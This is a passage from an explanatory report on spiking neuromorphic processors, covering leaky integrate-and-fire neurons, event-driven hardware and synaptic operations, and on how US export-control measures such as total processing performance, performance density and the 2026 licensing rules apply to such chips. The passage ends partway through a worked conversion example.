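# Spiking neuromorphic processors and performance thresholds based on multiply-accumulate operations

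## How does a spiking processor compute?

A spiking neuromorphic processor is a chip modelled loosely on the nervous system. Its basic units, called neurons, are inactive most of the time and send each other short signals, called spikes, only when enough input has built up. Companies and universities develop these chips mainly for devices that must run continuously on little power. They often rate them in synaptic operations per second, a count of the updates that arriving spikes cause. US export rules instead rate AI chips by a measure based on the maximum rate at which a chip can multiply numbers and add up the results. Comparing the two measures requires knowing how each kind of chip runs a neural network.

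Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, named these machines "neuromorphic" in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990). He estimated that the brain was about a billion times more energy-efficient than the digital technology of the day, and proposed building electronics on the brain's organizing principles. Caltech's *Carver Mead Earns Lifetime Contribution Award for Neuromorphic Engineering* reports that a prize jury credited him with establishing the entire field.

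### A layer as a matrix multiplication

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers, or "activations", by stored numbers called weights and adds up the products to get its outputs. The basic step is the multiply-accumulate operation, or MAC, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total (D = A × B + C). A layer with four inputs and three outputs has twelve weights and needs twelve MACs.

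Computing all of a layer's outputs together is a matrix multiplication. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes M × N × K MACs, according to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, which counts each MAC as two operations, a multiply and an add. A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs therefore takes about 67 million MACs, or 134 million operations, to process one list of inputs.

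Now suppose that three of the four inputs in the small layer are zero. Nine of the twelve MACs then multiply a weight by zero and leave the total unchanged. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models, normally performs them anyway. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) explains that a GPU's threads execute in lockstep, so a thread that skips a zero usually leaves its share of the hardware unused. Fetching only the weights for non-zero inputs would also require arranging the weights in memory differently from the way GPU software usually does.

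The fastest arithmetic units on NVIDIA's GPUs, the Tensor Cores, make skipping even harder. They work on whole blocks of numbers called tiles, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives 128 × 256 as the largest multiplication that one instruction covers. A tile takes the same amount of computation whether it is full or nearly empty. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a matrix slightly too large for its tiles makes the GPU execute 1.5 times as many operations, although the calculation needs only 0.39% more.

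One exception is 2:4 sparsity, a regular pattern in which two of every four consecutive weights are zero, which NVIDIA GPUs have supported in hardware since the Ampere generation. The hardware stores only the other two weights, along with small indices that record their positions, and uses those indices to select the matching inputs and skip the rest (*Compression Trinity*, 2026). The gain is nearly a factor of two, according to *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025). But this pattern applies to weights, which developers can prune to fit it beforehand, while zeros among the activations change with every input and can fall anywhere. For irregular zeros, a programmer can use the GPU's slower general-purpose cores, which have no tiles to fill. In the experiments in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, this helped only at densities below about 1%.

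Hardware that could skip every zero activation would gain much more. If ρ is the share of activations that are zero, its ideal throughput is the dense throughput divided by (1 − ρ), so a network with 90% zeros could run ten times as fast. Spiking chips aim to exploit this, but the formula is an upper bound because it assumes that finding and routing the non-zero values adds no overhead.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

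A conventional layer computes each output afresh as a number. A spiking neuron has a memory in the form of an internal value, the membrane potential, which rises as input arrives and drains away between inputs. When the potential crosses a threshold, the neuron emits a spike. The usual version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which goes back to experiments by Louis Lapicque in 1907. Lapicque stimulated the nerve of a frog's leg and concluded that a neuron behaves roughly like a circuit in which charge collects on a capacitor and leaks out through a resistor.

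Digital hardware handles this in discrete rounds called timesteps. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, give the update for one timestep as

U(t) = β × U(t−1) + W × X(t) − θ × S(t−1)

Here U is the membrane potential and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of it that carries over to the next timestep. X is the input, 1 if a spike has arrived and 0 if not, and W is the weight of the connection. A neuron with many inputs adds up one WX term for each. The output S is 1 if U is greater than the threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The last term resets the neuron after a spike by subtracting the threshold from its potential.

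Suppose β = 0.9, W = 0.5 and θ = 1, the example values in the same tutorial, and input spikes arrive at timesteps 1, 2 and 4.

| Timestep | Input spike? | Left after leak | Weighted input | Reset | New potential | Output spike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | no |
| 2 | yes | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 | no |
| 3 | no | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | no |
| 4 | yes | 0.77 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.27 | yes |
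| 5 | no | 1.14 | 0 | −1 | 0.14 | no |

The neuron in the table receives three spikes and fires once. The result depends heavily on how quickly its potential decays. *A noise based novel strategy for faster SNN training* (2022) uses the same threshold but keeps only half of the potential at each step. With that leak, the same three input spikes would bring the potential to 0.50, 0.75, 0.38 and 0.69, and the neuron would never fire. Models also differ in how they reset the potential after a spike. That paper sets it to zero, while *Time to Spike?* (2025) subtracts the threshold, as in the table.

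The arithmetic in the table differs slightly from a MAC. Because X is either 0 or 1, the hardware never has to multiply by it. When a spike arrives, the chip reads the weight and adds it. The only real multiplication is the leak, which the neuron needs once per timestep however many connections it has, including at timestep 3, when nothing arrived. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each therefore needs 1,000 leak multiplications per timestep and between zero and a million additions of weights, depending on how many spikes arrive. Designers of low-power chips often remove the leak by setting β to 1. Eshraghian and colleagues point out a drawback: an event from ten seconds ago then counts as much as one from a second ago.

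A single binary spike also carries very little information, so a network may need spikes over many timesteps to represent a brightness of, say, 0.7. The coding examples in the tutorial use 100 timesteps for one input. These extra timesteps can offset any saving within each one.

### Event-driven operation

Spiking neurons save work only on hardware that stays idle until a spike arrives, which engineers call event-driven operation. A GPU can also simulate spiking neurons, but it still processes the zeros that mark the absence of a spike.

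Yousefzadeh (2025), in *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays*, describes the design that most digital neuromorphic chips share. The chip is an array of many small processing cores linked by a network of shared wires. Each core has its own memory beside it, which holds the weights and current potentials of the neurons assigned to it. One core typically handles many neurons in turn, because its circuits are much faster than biological cells. Since the wires are shared, a spike travels as a small packet of data rather than as a bare electrical pulse, as it does in a nerve. The packet carries a label that identifies where the spike came from, and the receiving core uses this label to look up the right weights.

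In the small layer with four inputs and three outputs, the one non-zero input produces one packet. The receiving core reads three weights and adds each to the potential of the neuron it leads to. It does not read the other nine weights. Some chips also allow graded spikes, whose packets carry a number. The core multiplies each weight by that number before adding it, so it performs three MACs instead of three additions. Graded spikes require more bits and extra multiplications, but Yousefzadeh notes that a network may reach the same performance with fewer spikes.

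Skipping the nine weight reads matters at least as much as skipping the nine multiplications. On SENECA, the research chip used as the tutorial's running example, one access to data memory takes about ten times the power of a floating-point operation. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) identifies the shared channel between memory and processor in conventional machines as a bottleneck for both speed and energy. GPUs avoid this bottleneck by reusing each weight for many inputs at once, and without that reuse they fall far short of their peak rate. NVIDIA calculates that its V100 chip must do about 139 operations for every byte it loads to keep its Tensor Cores busy, but multiplying a matrix by a single list of inputs involves less than one operation per byte. A V100 working on one input at a time, with the weights in its main memory, could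 therefore reach less than 1% of its peak rate.

Event-driven chips suit signals that change little. An event camera reports only the pixels whose brightness has changed, so a still scene produces almost no spikes and leaves the processor with almost no work. Activity in the brain is also sparse, and Yousefzadeh reports that usually only 1 to 10% of neurons are active at any moment. When activity is dense, the advantage shrinks and overheads matter more. Each arriving spike makes the core read, update and write back the potential of every neuron it reaches. SENECA's developers halved both energy and running time by processing spikes in groups of four, which let the core read and write each potential once per group. In small layers, where a spike reaches only a few neurons, handling the packet can take longer than the arithmetic it triggers.

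An event-driven chip can have ample conventional arithmetic hardware. SENECA's first version did everything on simple general-purpose cores, and needed 7,000 microseconds and 34 microjoules for one pass through a small test network. Adding eight parallel arithmetic units to each core reduced this to 1,100 microseconds and 7 microjoules, and adding a dedicated controller for those units reduced it to 550 microseconds and 3 microjoules. An engineer can calculate the peak rate of such units from the chip's design, as with a GPU.

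### Digital and analog chips

Mead proposed using the physics of transistors to compute directly, a more radical idea than small processors exchanging packets. Mead estimated that an operation in a digital computer used about a million times the energy needed to switch one transistor. Charging the wires accounted for roughly a factor of 100, and using thousands of transistors to do what the physics of a few could do accounted for a factor of 10,000. Keeping data local would recover much of the first loss in either digital or analog circuits, but recovering the second required analog circuits, in which a voltage or current represents a value. Currents that flow into the same wire add up without an adder, and a capacitor accumulates them over time, much as a neuron's membrane does.

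Engineers still build such chips. *Fully Integrated Memristive Spiking Neural Network with Analog Neurons* (2025) presents one that stores its weights in a 128 × 24 array of memristors, which are components that keep the electrical resistance they are set to. Its neurons store their potentials on capacitors. A digital chip stores the same quantities as binary numbers and updates them with logic circuits.

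Analog circuits can run on extremely little power, but each new manufacturing process requires a redesign, and noise becomes a bigger problem as the components shrink. Digital designs are easier to move to better processes, and Yousefzadeh argues that they may be more efficient overall for that reason. The large programmable spiking chips are digital, and what follows is mainly about them. They also suit a comparison with export thresholds, since the US rule of October 2023 covers chips with "one or more digital processing units". What counts as an operation is much less clear in an analog array, where the sum forms on a wire.

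### Why governments look at peak arithmetic

A government that wants to limit who can build advanced AI needs something it can measure before a chip is sold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for hardware because developers have reliably obtained more capable systems by training them with more computation, and because chips, unlike data or algorithms, are physical goods that officials can count and withhold. A chip's peak rate is a convenient measure because it follows from the design and does not depend on what the buyer runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which introduced the current US score, total processing performance, justified its limits by the chips' usefulness for training large AI models with military applications. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the think tank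 IAPS, likewise describes the score as a proxy for training capability, on the grounds that chips with higher scores let developers train models faster and more cheaply. The proxy is reasonable for GPUs, which mainly perform dense matrix multiplication, including the multiplications by zero. It depends on those multiplications being performed, because a chip that skips them can compute the same layer with far fewer operations than the peak-rate method assumes.

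## What does the US export threshold for AI chips count?

US exporters check whether a product needs a licence by looking it up in the Commerce Control List, which numbers each kind of controlled item. Advanced AI chips are in entry 3A090, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created in October 2022. A year later, BIS replaced the original test with simpler paragraphs after companies complained that only a small group of specialists could follow the rule.

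The current text is in *The Commerce Control List*, which the government publishes online in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). The limits are still those of 2023, but the notes have new numbers. Technical Note 2 now defines the score, after a new Technical Note 1 on counting transistors. The definition was already in Technical Note 2 in February 2025, when BIS reprinted the whole entry in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

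BIS has since amended the entry. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), published in April, changed only a date. The rule of 19 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), changed more, but its summary lists no change to the limits or the formula, and neither does the law firm Morrison Foerster's overview, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

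The November rule changed the list of destinations. A listing in 3A090 means that exporters need a licence for certain countries, not that exports are banned. These countries now include China and the others under a US arms embargo, two further groups of countries, and Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. The rule also formally ended a worldwide licence requirement that BIS had never enforced.

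### Which chips the entry covers

Entry 3A090 applies to integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units". A note lists GPUs, tensor processing units, neural processors, in-memory processors, vision processors, programmable logic and several others as examples. The list makes no exception for chips that compute only when a signal arrives, so a spiking processor faces the same test as a GPU. Some in-memory processors do arithmetic with analog currents, and their makers could dispute which parts are "digital processing units". But such a chip has little chance of escaping the entry altogether if it also contains ordinary digital cores.

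Whether a chip in this broad class needs a licence depends on its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of MACs per second, in trillions. The formula doubles this number because datasheets count each MAC as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is often the figure a maker lists as TOPS (trillions of operations per second) or, for floating-point numbers, teraFLOPS. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter calculates a TPP for each and adds them up.

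The formula counts only multiply-accumulate operations (MACs). Comparing numbers, adding without multiplying, fetching data from memory and routing messages between cores do not raise a chip's score.

The bit length is that of whichever input to the multiplication has more bits, A or B in D = A × B + C. The length of the running total does not count, although chips usually store it with more bits. A unit that multiplies 8-bit activations by 4-bit weights and adds the products to a 32-bit total therefore has a bit length of 8.

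Multiplying by the bit length puts chips that use different number formats on one scale. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. By the same formula, the chip would need 1,200 trillion at 4 bits or 4,800 trillion at 1 bit. If a chip can run MACs in several formats, the exporter uses the format with the highest TPP.

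### Peak rate and sparsity

BIS uses the theoretical maximum rate, and assumes that this is the highest value the manufacturer claims "in annual or brochure" (presumably a misprint for "manual"). For a GPU, the theoretical maximum and the advertised figure usually agree, because the manufacturer calculates the advertised figure by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by their speed. They can differ for a spiking chip. If a company advertises only synaptic operations per second, it has claimed nothing about MACs, and an exporter would have to work out the peak MAC rate from the design.

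The score does not depend on how fast the chip runs in practice. The NVIDIA V100 from the earlier example gets the same score whether it processes one input at a time, at less than 1% of its peak, or is fully used.

Makers of chips that can skip zeros often advertise a higher, dense-equivalent rate that counts the skipped multiplications as performed. If a chip processes both sparse and dense matrices, BIS defines its TPP as the value for dense ones, which excludes the skipped multiplications. The note makes sense for GPUs, whose 2:4 sparsity at most doubles the advertised rate.

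TPP doesn't reflect the speedup from skipping zeros, which matters much more for a chip designed to skip them. A hypothetical event-driven chip that performs 50 trillion 8-bit MACs per second has a TPP of 2 × 50 × 8 = 800, below every limit in 3A090. If 90% of a network's activations are zero and skipping them takes no time, the chip runs the network as fast as a dense chip that performs 500 trillion MACs per second and has a TPP of 8,000. Real chips fall short of this ideal, but the event-driven chip's TPP would still be 800 however well it skipped.

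The note arguably excludes purely event-driven chips, because it refers to chips that handle "both sparse and dense matrices". Excluding them would make little difference, since an exporter would still have to report the peak rate of multiply-accumulate computation, and multiplications that the hardware skips are hard to count as part of that rate. The exclusion would matter more if the maker advertised a dense-equivalent rate, because BIS takes the highest claimed value as the maximum.

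### The H200 as a yardstick

One example is NVIDIA's H200, a data-centre GPU for training and running large models. NVIDIA's datasheet gives its 8-bit and 16-bit Tensor Core rates with sparsity, so an exporter has to halve them before doing the calculation.

| Number format | Advertised rate (trillion operations per second) | Dense rate | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 3,958 (with sparsity) | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
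| 16-bit | 1,979 (with sparsity) | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| 64-bit | 67 | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |

The H200's score is therefore about 15,800, more than three times the main limit of 4,800. The 8-bit and 16-bit formats give the same score because the Tensor Cores run exactly twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. If the score were based on the sparse rate, it would be 31,664.

The H200 also has slower general-purpose cores, which NVIDIA rates at 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Adding them as a separate processing unit would bring the total to almost 18,000. The commonly used figure of 15,800 leaves them out, but it is close enough for comparing the H200 with chips whose scores differ from its own by a factor of ten or more.

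### The limits and performance density

Entry 3A090 combines the TPP with a second quantity, performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Together they give four ways for a processor to fall under the entry:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
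| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

Without the density limits, a buyer could replace one large chip with several small ones that each score just under 4,800. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 falls under paragraph a if its area is 337 mm² or less, because its density is then above 5.92. It falls under paragraph b if its area is larger than that but no more than 625 mm², and outside the entry if it is larger still. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 would need an area of more than 2,500 mm² to fall outside the entry, about three times the largest area that standard lithography machines can print as one piece of silicon. The density limits do not apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600.

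BIS includes in the area only logic dies (pieces of silicon that compute, rather than store data) made with non-planar transistors. In a planar transistor, current flows through a flat channel at the surface. Non-planar designs raise the channel into a fin or wrap the control electrode around it, and most manufacturers switched to them at the generation they call 16 or 14 nanometres. Adding a planar die to the package therefore does not lower the density. A chip with a TPP of 2,000, a 300 mm² non-planar die and a 400 mm² planar one has a density of 6.7, whereas counting both dies would give 2.9.

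If every die is planar, the countable area is zero and the division is undefined. The density limits then presumably do not apply, leaving only the limit of 4,800. This matters for neuromorphic chips because research groups and small companies often use older, cheaper manufacturing processes.

On non-planar chips, storing the weights beside the arithmetic units lowers the density, because BIS counts the whole area of a logic die, including the parts that hold memory. Suppose a design has a TPP of 1,800 and 200 mm² of arithmetic circuits. If its weights are in separate memory chips, its density is 9 and it falls under paragraph a. Adding 400 mm² of memory to the die lowers the density to 3, and the entry no longer covers the chip, although it can do just as much arithmetic and can probably reach its weights faster.

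### Chips for other uses than data centres

Three of the four paragraphs matter only for chips designed or marketed for data centres, because a note to the entry exempts any other chip with a TPP below 4,800. A company that sells processors for cameras, drones or hearing aids therefore has only one limit to consider, a TPP of 4,800, whatever the area of its chips. If it began to market the same chip to data centres, the limits of 1,600 and 2,400 would also apply.

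A chip above 4,800 stays in the entry even if its maker sells it only for uses outside data centres. The exporter may then be able to use one of two licence exceptions, Notified Advanced Computing and Advanced Computing Authorized, instead of applying for an ordinary licence. Data-centre chips in paragraph b are also eligible for these exceptions.

Foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, must also presume that any advanced logic chip they export belongs in paragraph a and is meant for data centres, unless they can show otherwise. They can do this with an attestation of the TPP and performance density from a designer that BIS has approved or provisionally authorized, or in some cases by showing that the transistor count is low. Under the text in force in August 2026, the ceiling was 30 billion transistors for the finished package, rising to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion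 from 2029 for packages without high-bandwidth memory. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer of these options to designers in countries that face a licence requirement.

Unlike the TPP, a transistor count includes memory on the die. The usual on-die memory, SRAM, needs six transistors per bit, so a chip with about 625 megabytes of it would have 30 billion transistors in that memory alone. But the count only determines who has to prove what, so a chip above the ceiling with a low TPP is still outside 3A090 once a suitable designer has vouched for its TPP.

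### The lower entry, 3A991.p

Chips that fall short of the limits in 3A090 may still fall under entry 3A991.p, which BIS added in October 2022 for integrated circuits that no other entry covers. *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a guide to the new entries by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives the entry's threshold as "a processing performance of 8 TOPS or more". If a MAC counts as two operations, as in 3A090, a chip that does 8 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 64, which is 1/25 of the lowest limit in 3A090 and about 1/250 of the H200's score.

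Unlike 3A090, the 8 TOPS threshold does not multiply the rate by the bit length, so 8 trillion operations per second count the same on 4-bit numbers as on 32-bit numbers. The 2023 text also has no note restricting the count to dense matrices. If a chip performs 1 trillion operations per second but its maker advertises it as equivalent to a dense chip performing 10 trillion, whether it exceeds 8 TOPS depends on which figure is counted. The wording refers to operations in general, so it leaves more room than 3A090 does for counting additions that involve no multiplication.

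Crossing this threshold has much milder consequences and does not put a chip in the same category as an H200. BIS controls 3A991 only for anti-terrorism reasons, and that requirement alone affects few destinations. In 2023, BIS made chips in 3A991.p eligible for an existing licence exception for consumer communication devices. A listing can still matter for particular buyers and uses.

### The January 2026 rule and memory bandwidth

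A third set of numbers decides how BIS treats applications to sell 3A090 chips to China. Until January 2026 BIS reviewed these under a presumption of denial. On 8 December 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of the H200 and of AMD's competing MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee. BIS carried this out in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It now decides case by case on exports from the United States to users in China and Macau if the chip has

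- a TPP below 21,000, and
- a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

DRAM, the standard type of main memory, sits on separate chips outside the processor die, and the bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between the memory and the processor. The chips that the rule names fall within both limits. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. According to AMD's published figures, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so the TPP limit is less than half a percent above the chip's TPP.

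The applicant must also keep the total TPP of the chips it sends to China and Macau to no more than half the total TPP of the same product it has shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must check each shipment, but may test just a sample. The buyer must have procedures to keep military users and other barred parties from using the chips remotely. Sales from third countries to China remain under a presumption of denial.

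These numbers do not create a new licence requirement. A chip below the limits of 3A090 does not need this kind of licence, so the rule concerns a spiking processor only if its TPP is already high. The rule therefore does not cover capable chips with a low TPP, even though its bandwidth limit does not depend on a chip's peak arithmetic performance.

For GPUs, bandwidth is a sensible second measure. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip must read the model's weights for each token. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H200 serving a single user can read them at most 4,800 / 70 ≈ 69 times per second, however fast its Tensor Cores are. BIS also controls high-bandwidth memory separately, under paragraph 3A090.c, which covers memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package.

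But total DRAM bandwidth counts only traffic between the processor and DRAM chips, whether these are in the same package or elsewhere on the board. It excludes reads from memory on the processor die, where many neuromorphic chips keep all their weights. A chip with 1,000 cores, each reading 16 bytes from its own on-die memory 500 million times per second, would read 8,000 gigabytes per second in total. That is more than the rule allows a GPU to draw from DRAM, but the chip's total DRAM bandwidth would be zero.

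The comparison makes the neuromorphic chip look better than it is on memory capacity. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of DRAM in its package. Holding 70 gigabytes of weights in SRAM would take about 3.4 trillion transistors, more than 40 times as many as the H200's processor die contains. A large model would therefore have to be spread over many chips that keep their weights on the die, and the links between those chips could limit its speed. The January rule requires applicants to report the data rate of such links, which it calls "interconnect bandwidth", but sets no limit on it.

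## Why is a synaptic operation not a multiply-accumulate?

A synaptic operation, or SynOp, is the work a chip does when one spike arrives at one connection. The chip fetches the connection's weight and adds it to the membrane potential of the receiving neuron. A spike that reaches 1,000 neurons causes 1,000 SynOps, and a timestep without spikes causes none.

*SPEAR* (2025), which presents a method for pruning spiking networks, counts the SynOps of a whole network as

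SynOps = Σ (spikes that neuron k fires × connections leading out of neuron k)

where the sum runs over all neurons. Different inputs make different neurons fire, so the count varies from sample to sample, and the paper uses the average over a dataset.

According to *Benchmarking Physical Performance of Neural Inference Circuits* (2019), a synaptic operation (SynOp) is a MAC in a non-spiking network but one spike crossing one connection in a spiking network. A spiking neuron may need several incoming spikes before it fires, so several SynOps can correspond to one MAC. Developers have also rated their chips in joules per inference or spikes per neuron. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that this variety of units made systematic comparison impossible.

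### What a SynOp includes

Adding a weight is only part of what a chip does when a spike arrives. *A 0.086-mm2 12.7-pJ/SOP 64k-Synapse 256-Neuron Online-Learning Digital Spiking Neuromorphic Processor* (Frenkel, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps for ODIN, a small research chip with 256 neurons. Each synaptic operation (SynOp) takes two clock cycles. ODIN reads the state of the receiving neuron in the first cycle, then combines that state with the weight and writes the result back in the second. Because the chip can learn while it runs, it may also change the weight. The developers' figure for energy per SynOp includes all of this, plus the controller and the scheduler that puts spikes in order.

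Other researchers count neuron updates separately from synaptic operations. *SpikeAid* (2026), a design for a spiking hearing aid, records one "NeuronOP" for every neuron at every timestep, whether or not the neuron fires. *Beyond Low-Pass Dynamics* (2026) counts these updates as MACs rather than SynOps. For networks with a reservoir of 800 neurons, the updates take 1,600 MACs per timestep with ordinary leaky neurons and 3,200 with neurons that respond to particular frequencies.

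Leaving out neuron updates understates the work most in networks with the sparsest spiking. In a layer of 1,000 leaky neurons with 1,000 inputs each, 100 spikes cause 100,000 SynOps, and the 1,000 leak multiplications add only 1%. A single spike causes 1,000 SynOps, so the leak multiplications double the work.

The hardware can also perform more SynOps than the network requires. ODIN responds to an ordinary spike by updating all 256 of its neurons. If the firing neuron connects to only ten others, a count based on the network gives 10 SynOps and a count based on the chip gives 256.

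These differences affect published energy figures. Frenkel and colleagues give 8.4, 12.7 or 54 picojoules per SynOp for the same chip, depending on whether they include standby power and how fast the neurons fire. *Bottom-up and top-down approaches for the design of neuromorphic processing systems* (2021), a review that compares twelve chips, notes that developers have no standard procedure for measuring energy per SynOp and include different parts of the chip's power.

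### Binary and graded spikes

When the input is a binary spike, the multiplication in a MAC "degenerates to a copy" of the weight (*Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction*, 2026), leaving only the addition. A chip that handles only binary spikes therefore needs no multipliers at its connections.

The addition is still equivalent to a MAC in which one input is 1, and a regulator might insist on counting it that way. But the export formula counts only MACs, so the maker could reply that a circuit without a multiplier performs none and that its connections add nothing to the score.

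This argument applies only to binary spikes, because a SynOp with a graded spike is exactly one MAC. The first version of Intel's Loihi chip sent only binary spikes. According to Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2*, a spike on Loihi 2 can carry an integer of up to 32 bits, which the receiving core multiplies by each weight. A SynOp on Loihi 2 can therefore be an addition or a MAC, depending on the program.

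Intel introduced graded spikes partly to run what it calls sigma-delta networks. A neuron in such a network calculates a numerical activation but sends a message only when the value has changed significantly. If an activation rises from 50 to 53, the message carries the number 3, and each receiving neuron adds three times the connection's weight to its running total. The network does the same arithmetic as a conventional one but skips the multiplications for inputs that have stayed the same. In simulations of a nine-layer network, Intel found this method more than ten times as fast and as energy-efficient as the older one on the first Loihi, where the rate of binary spikes represented each value. Some of that gain comes from the newer chip.

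Restricting the weights to a few values can also remove the need to multiply. The language model in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* has 8-bit activations, but its weights are all −1, 0 or +1, so a chip only has to subtract, ignore or add each activation. Running the same model on a GPU would not lower the GPU's TPP.

### Which bit length?

The TPP formula takes its bit length from the longer input, so a SynOp with a one-bit spike and an 8-bit weight would have a bit length of 8. An engineer could defend a lower number, because multiplying an 8-bit activation by an 8-bit weight takes up to eight additions, one for each bit of the activation, with the weight shifted one place further each time. A SynOp needs only one addition, so it would count as an eighth of an 8-bit MAC, which gives the same score as a bit length of 1.

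Weight lengths also differ between chips. The 2021 review lists 1-bit weights for IBM's TrueNorth and weights of 1 to 9 bits for the first Loihi. With graded spikes, the message can be the longer input. Loihi 2 allows 32-bit messages but, according to Intel, programs typically use only 8 bits. At the same rate of operations, using 32 bits instead of 8 quadruples the TPP. BIS requires the format with the highest score, so the TPP depends on whether the chip can process 32-bit messages as fast as 8-bit ones.

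### A fixed peak and a variable count

Unlike MacTOPS, the number of SynOps per second depends on what the chip is doing. ODIN's clock runs at 75 MHz at the voltage its developers used for their measurements, and a SynOp takes two cycles, so the chip can perform at most 37.5 million SynOps per second. If all 256 neurons fire ten times a second, roughly as biological neurons might, it performs about 650,000 SynOps per second, less than 2% of the maximum.

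For TrueNorth, EDACafe (2019) reports 46 billion SynOps per second per watt on a typical network and 400 billion on a network with high spike rates and many active connections. The higher figure comes from the network that makes less use of the chip's ability to stay idle. A company could truthfully publish either figure, but only the maximum rate is comparable to MacTOPS, and a datasheet that gives a rate measured in a demonstration may not include the maximum.

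### Density, timesteps and the break-even point

How much work a spiking chip saves on a given network depends on two numbers. One is the activation density, the fraction of a layer's inputs that are not zero in an average timestep. The other is T, the number of timesteps the network spends on one input. A conventional chip processes fully connected layers with

dense MACs = Σ (inputs × outputs)

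where the sum runs over the layers. A spiking chip performs work only for the non-zero inputs, but repeats it at every timestep:

SynOps = T × Σ (density × inputs × outputs)

Dividing the sum in the second formula by the dense MACs gives the effective MAC density, r:

r = Σ (density × inputs × outputs) / Σ (inputs × outputs)

The ratio r is the average of the layers' densities weighted by layer size, so making a small layer extremely sparse hardly lowers it. Suppose a network has a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs at 50% density, followed by one with 1,000 inputs and 10 outputs at 2%. The large layer needs 500,000 of its 1,000,000 operations and the small one needs 200 of its 10,000, so r is 500,200 / 1,010,000, or 49.5%, whereas the unweighted average of the densities is 26%.

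The share of silent neurons can overstate how many MACs a network avoids. *The neurobench framework for benchmarking neuromorphic computing algorithms and systems* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2025) reports on a conventional network that finds cars and pedestrians in event-camera recordings. On average 63% of its neurons' outputs were zero, but 87% of the MACs remained. This was because some layers rescale the outputs before the next multiplication, which turns zeros into other numbers, and because the neurons that were usually silent tended to have fewer outgoing connections.

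Combining the formulas gives

SynOps = r × T × dense MACs

so the spiking version needs fewer operations only if r × T is less than 1. At 10% density, it breaks even at ten timesteps. The product also has a simple meaning for binary spikes: it is the average number of spikes that each connection carries while the network processes one input. A spiking network breaks even when that average is exactly one spike per connection, however many timesteps it spreads them over.

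A conventional chip needs 1 million MACs to compute a fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. If 10% of the inputs spike in each timestep, a spiking chip performs 100,000 SynOps per timestep, because each of the 100 spikes reaches 1,000 neurons. With one timestep, that is a tenth of the conventional chip's operations. Four timesteps require 400,000 SynOps, and twenty require 2 million, twice the conventional chip's total.

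Using only one timestep limits precision, however. If a neuron represents a value by how many binary spikes it fires, it can represent only T + 1 values in T timesteps. That gives two values with one timestep, five with four and 21 with twenty. Matching all 256 values of an 8-bit activation would take 255 timesteps. At 10% density, that means 25.5 times as many operations as in the dense layer. The 2021 review concludes that coding values by spike rate is unlikely to give any power advantage over conventional networks. Graded spikes avoid the problem because a single message can carry all 8 bits, but they require multiplication.

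Some networks are far below the break-even point. The spiking network in *Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction*, which reconstructs images from the activity of retinal cells, needs about 5 billion SynOps per sample, while a dense network of the same architecture would need 68 billion MACs, so r × T is about 0.07. The paper compares only operations and estimated energy, and does not claim that a conventional network trained for the task would need all 68 billion MACs to do equally well. Because an addition takes less energy than a MAC, the break-even point for energy can be above r × T = 1.

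### One chip under three counting rules

TPP measures a rate, so converting the example requires a chip of a given speed. Suppose a chip can perform at most 10 trillion SynOps per second with 8-bit weights, and take the bit length as 8. There are at least three ways to turn this into a TPP:

- Count each SynOp as a MAC. The chip has a MacTOPS of 10 and a TPP of 2 × 10 × 8 = 160.
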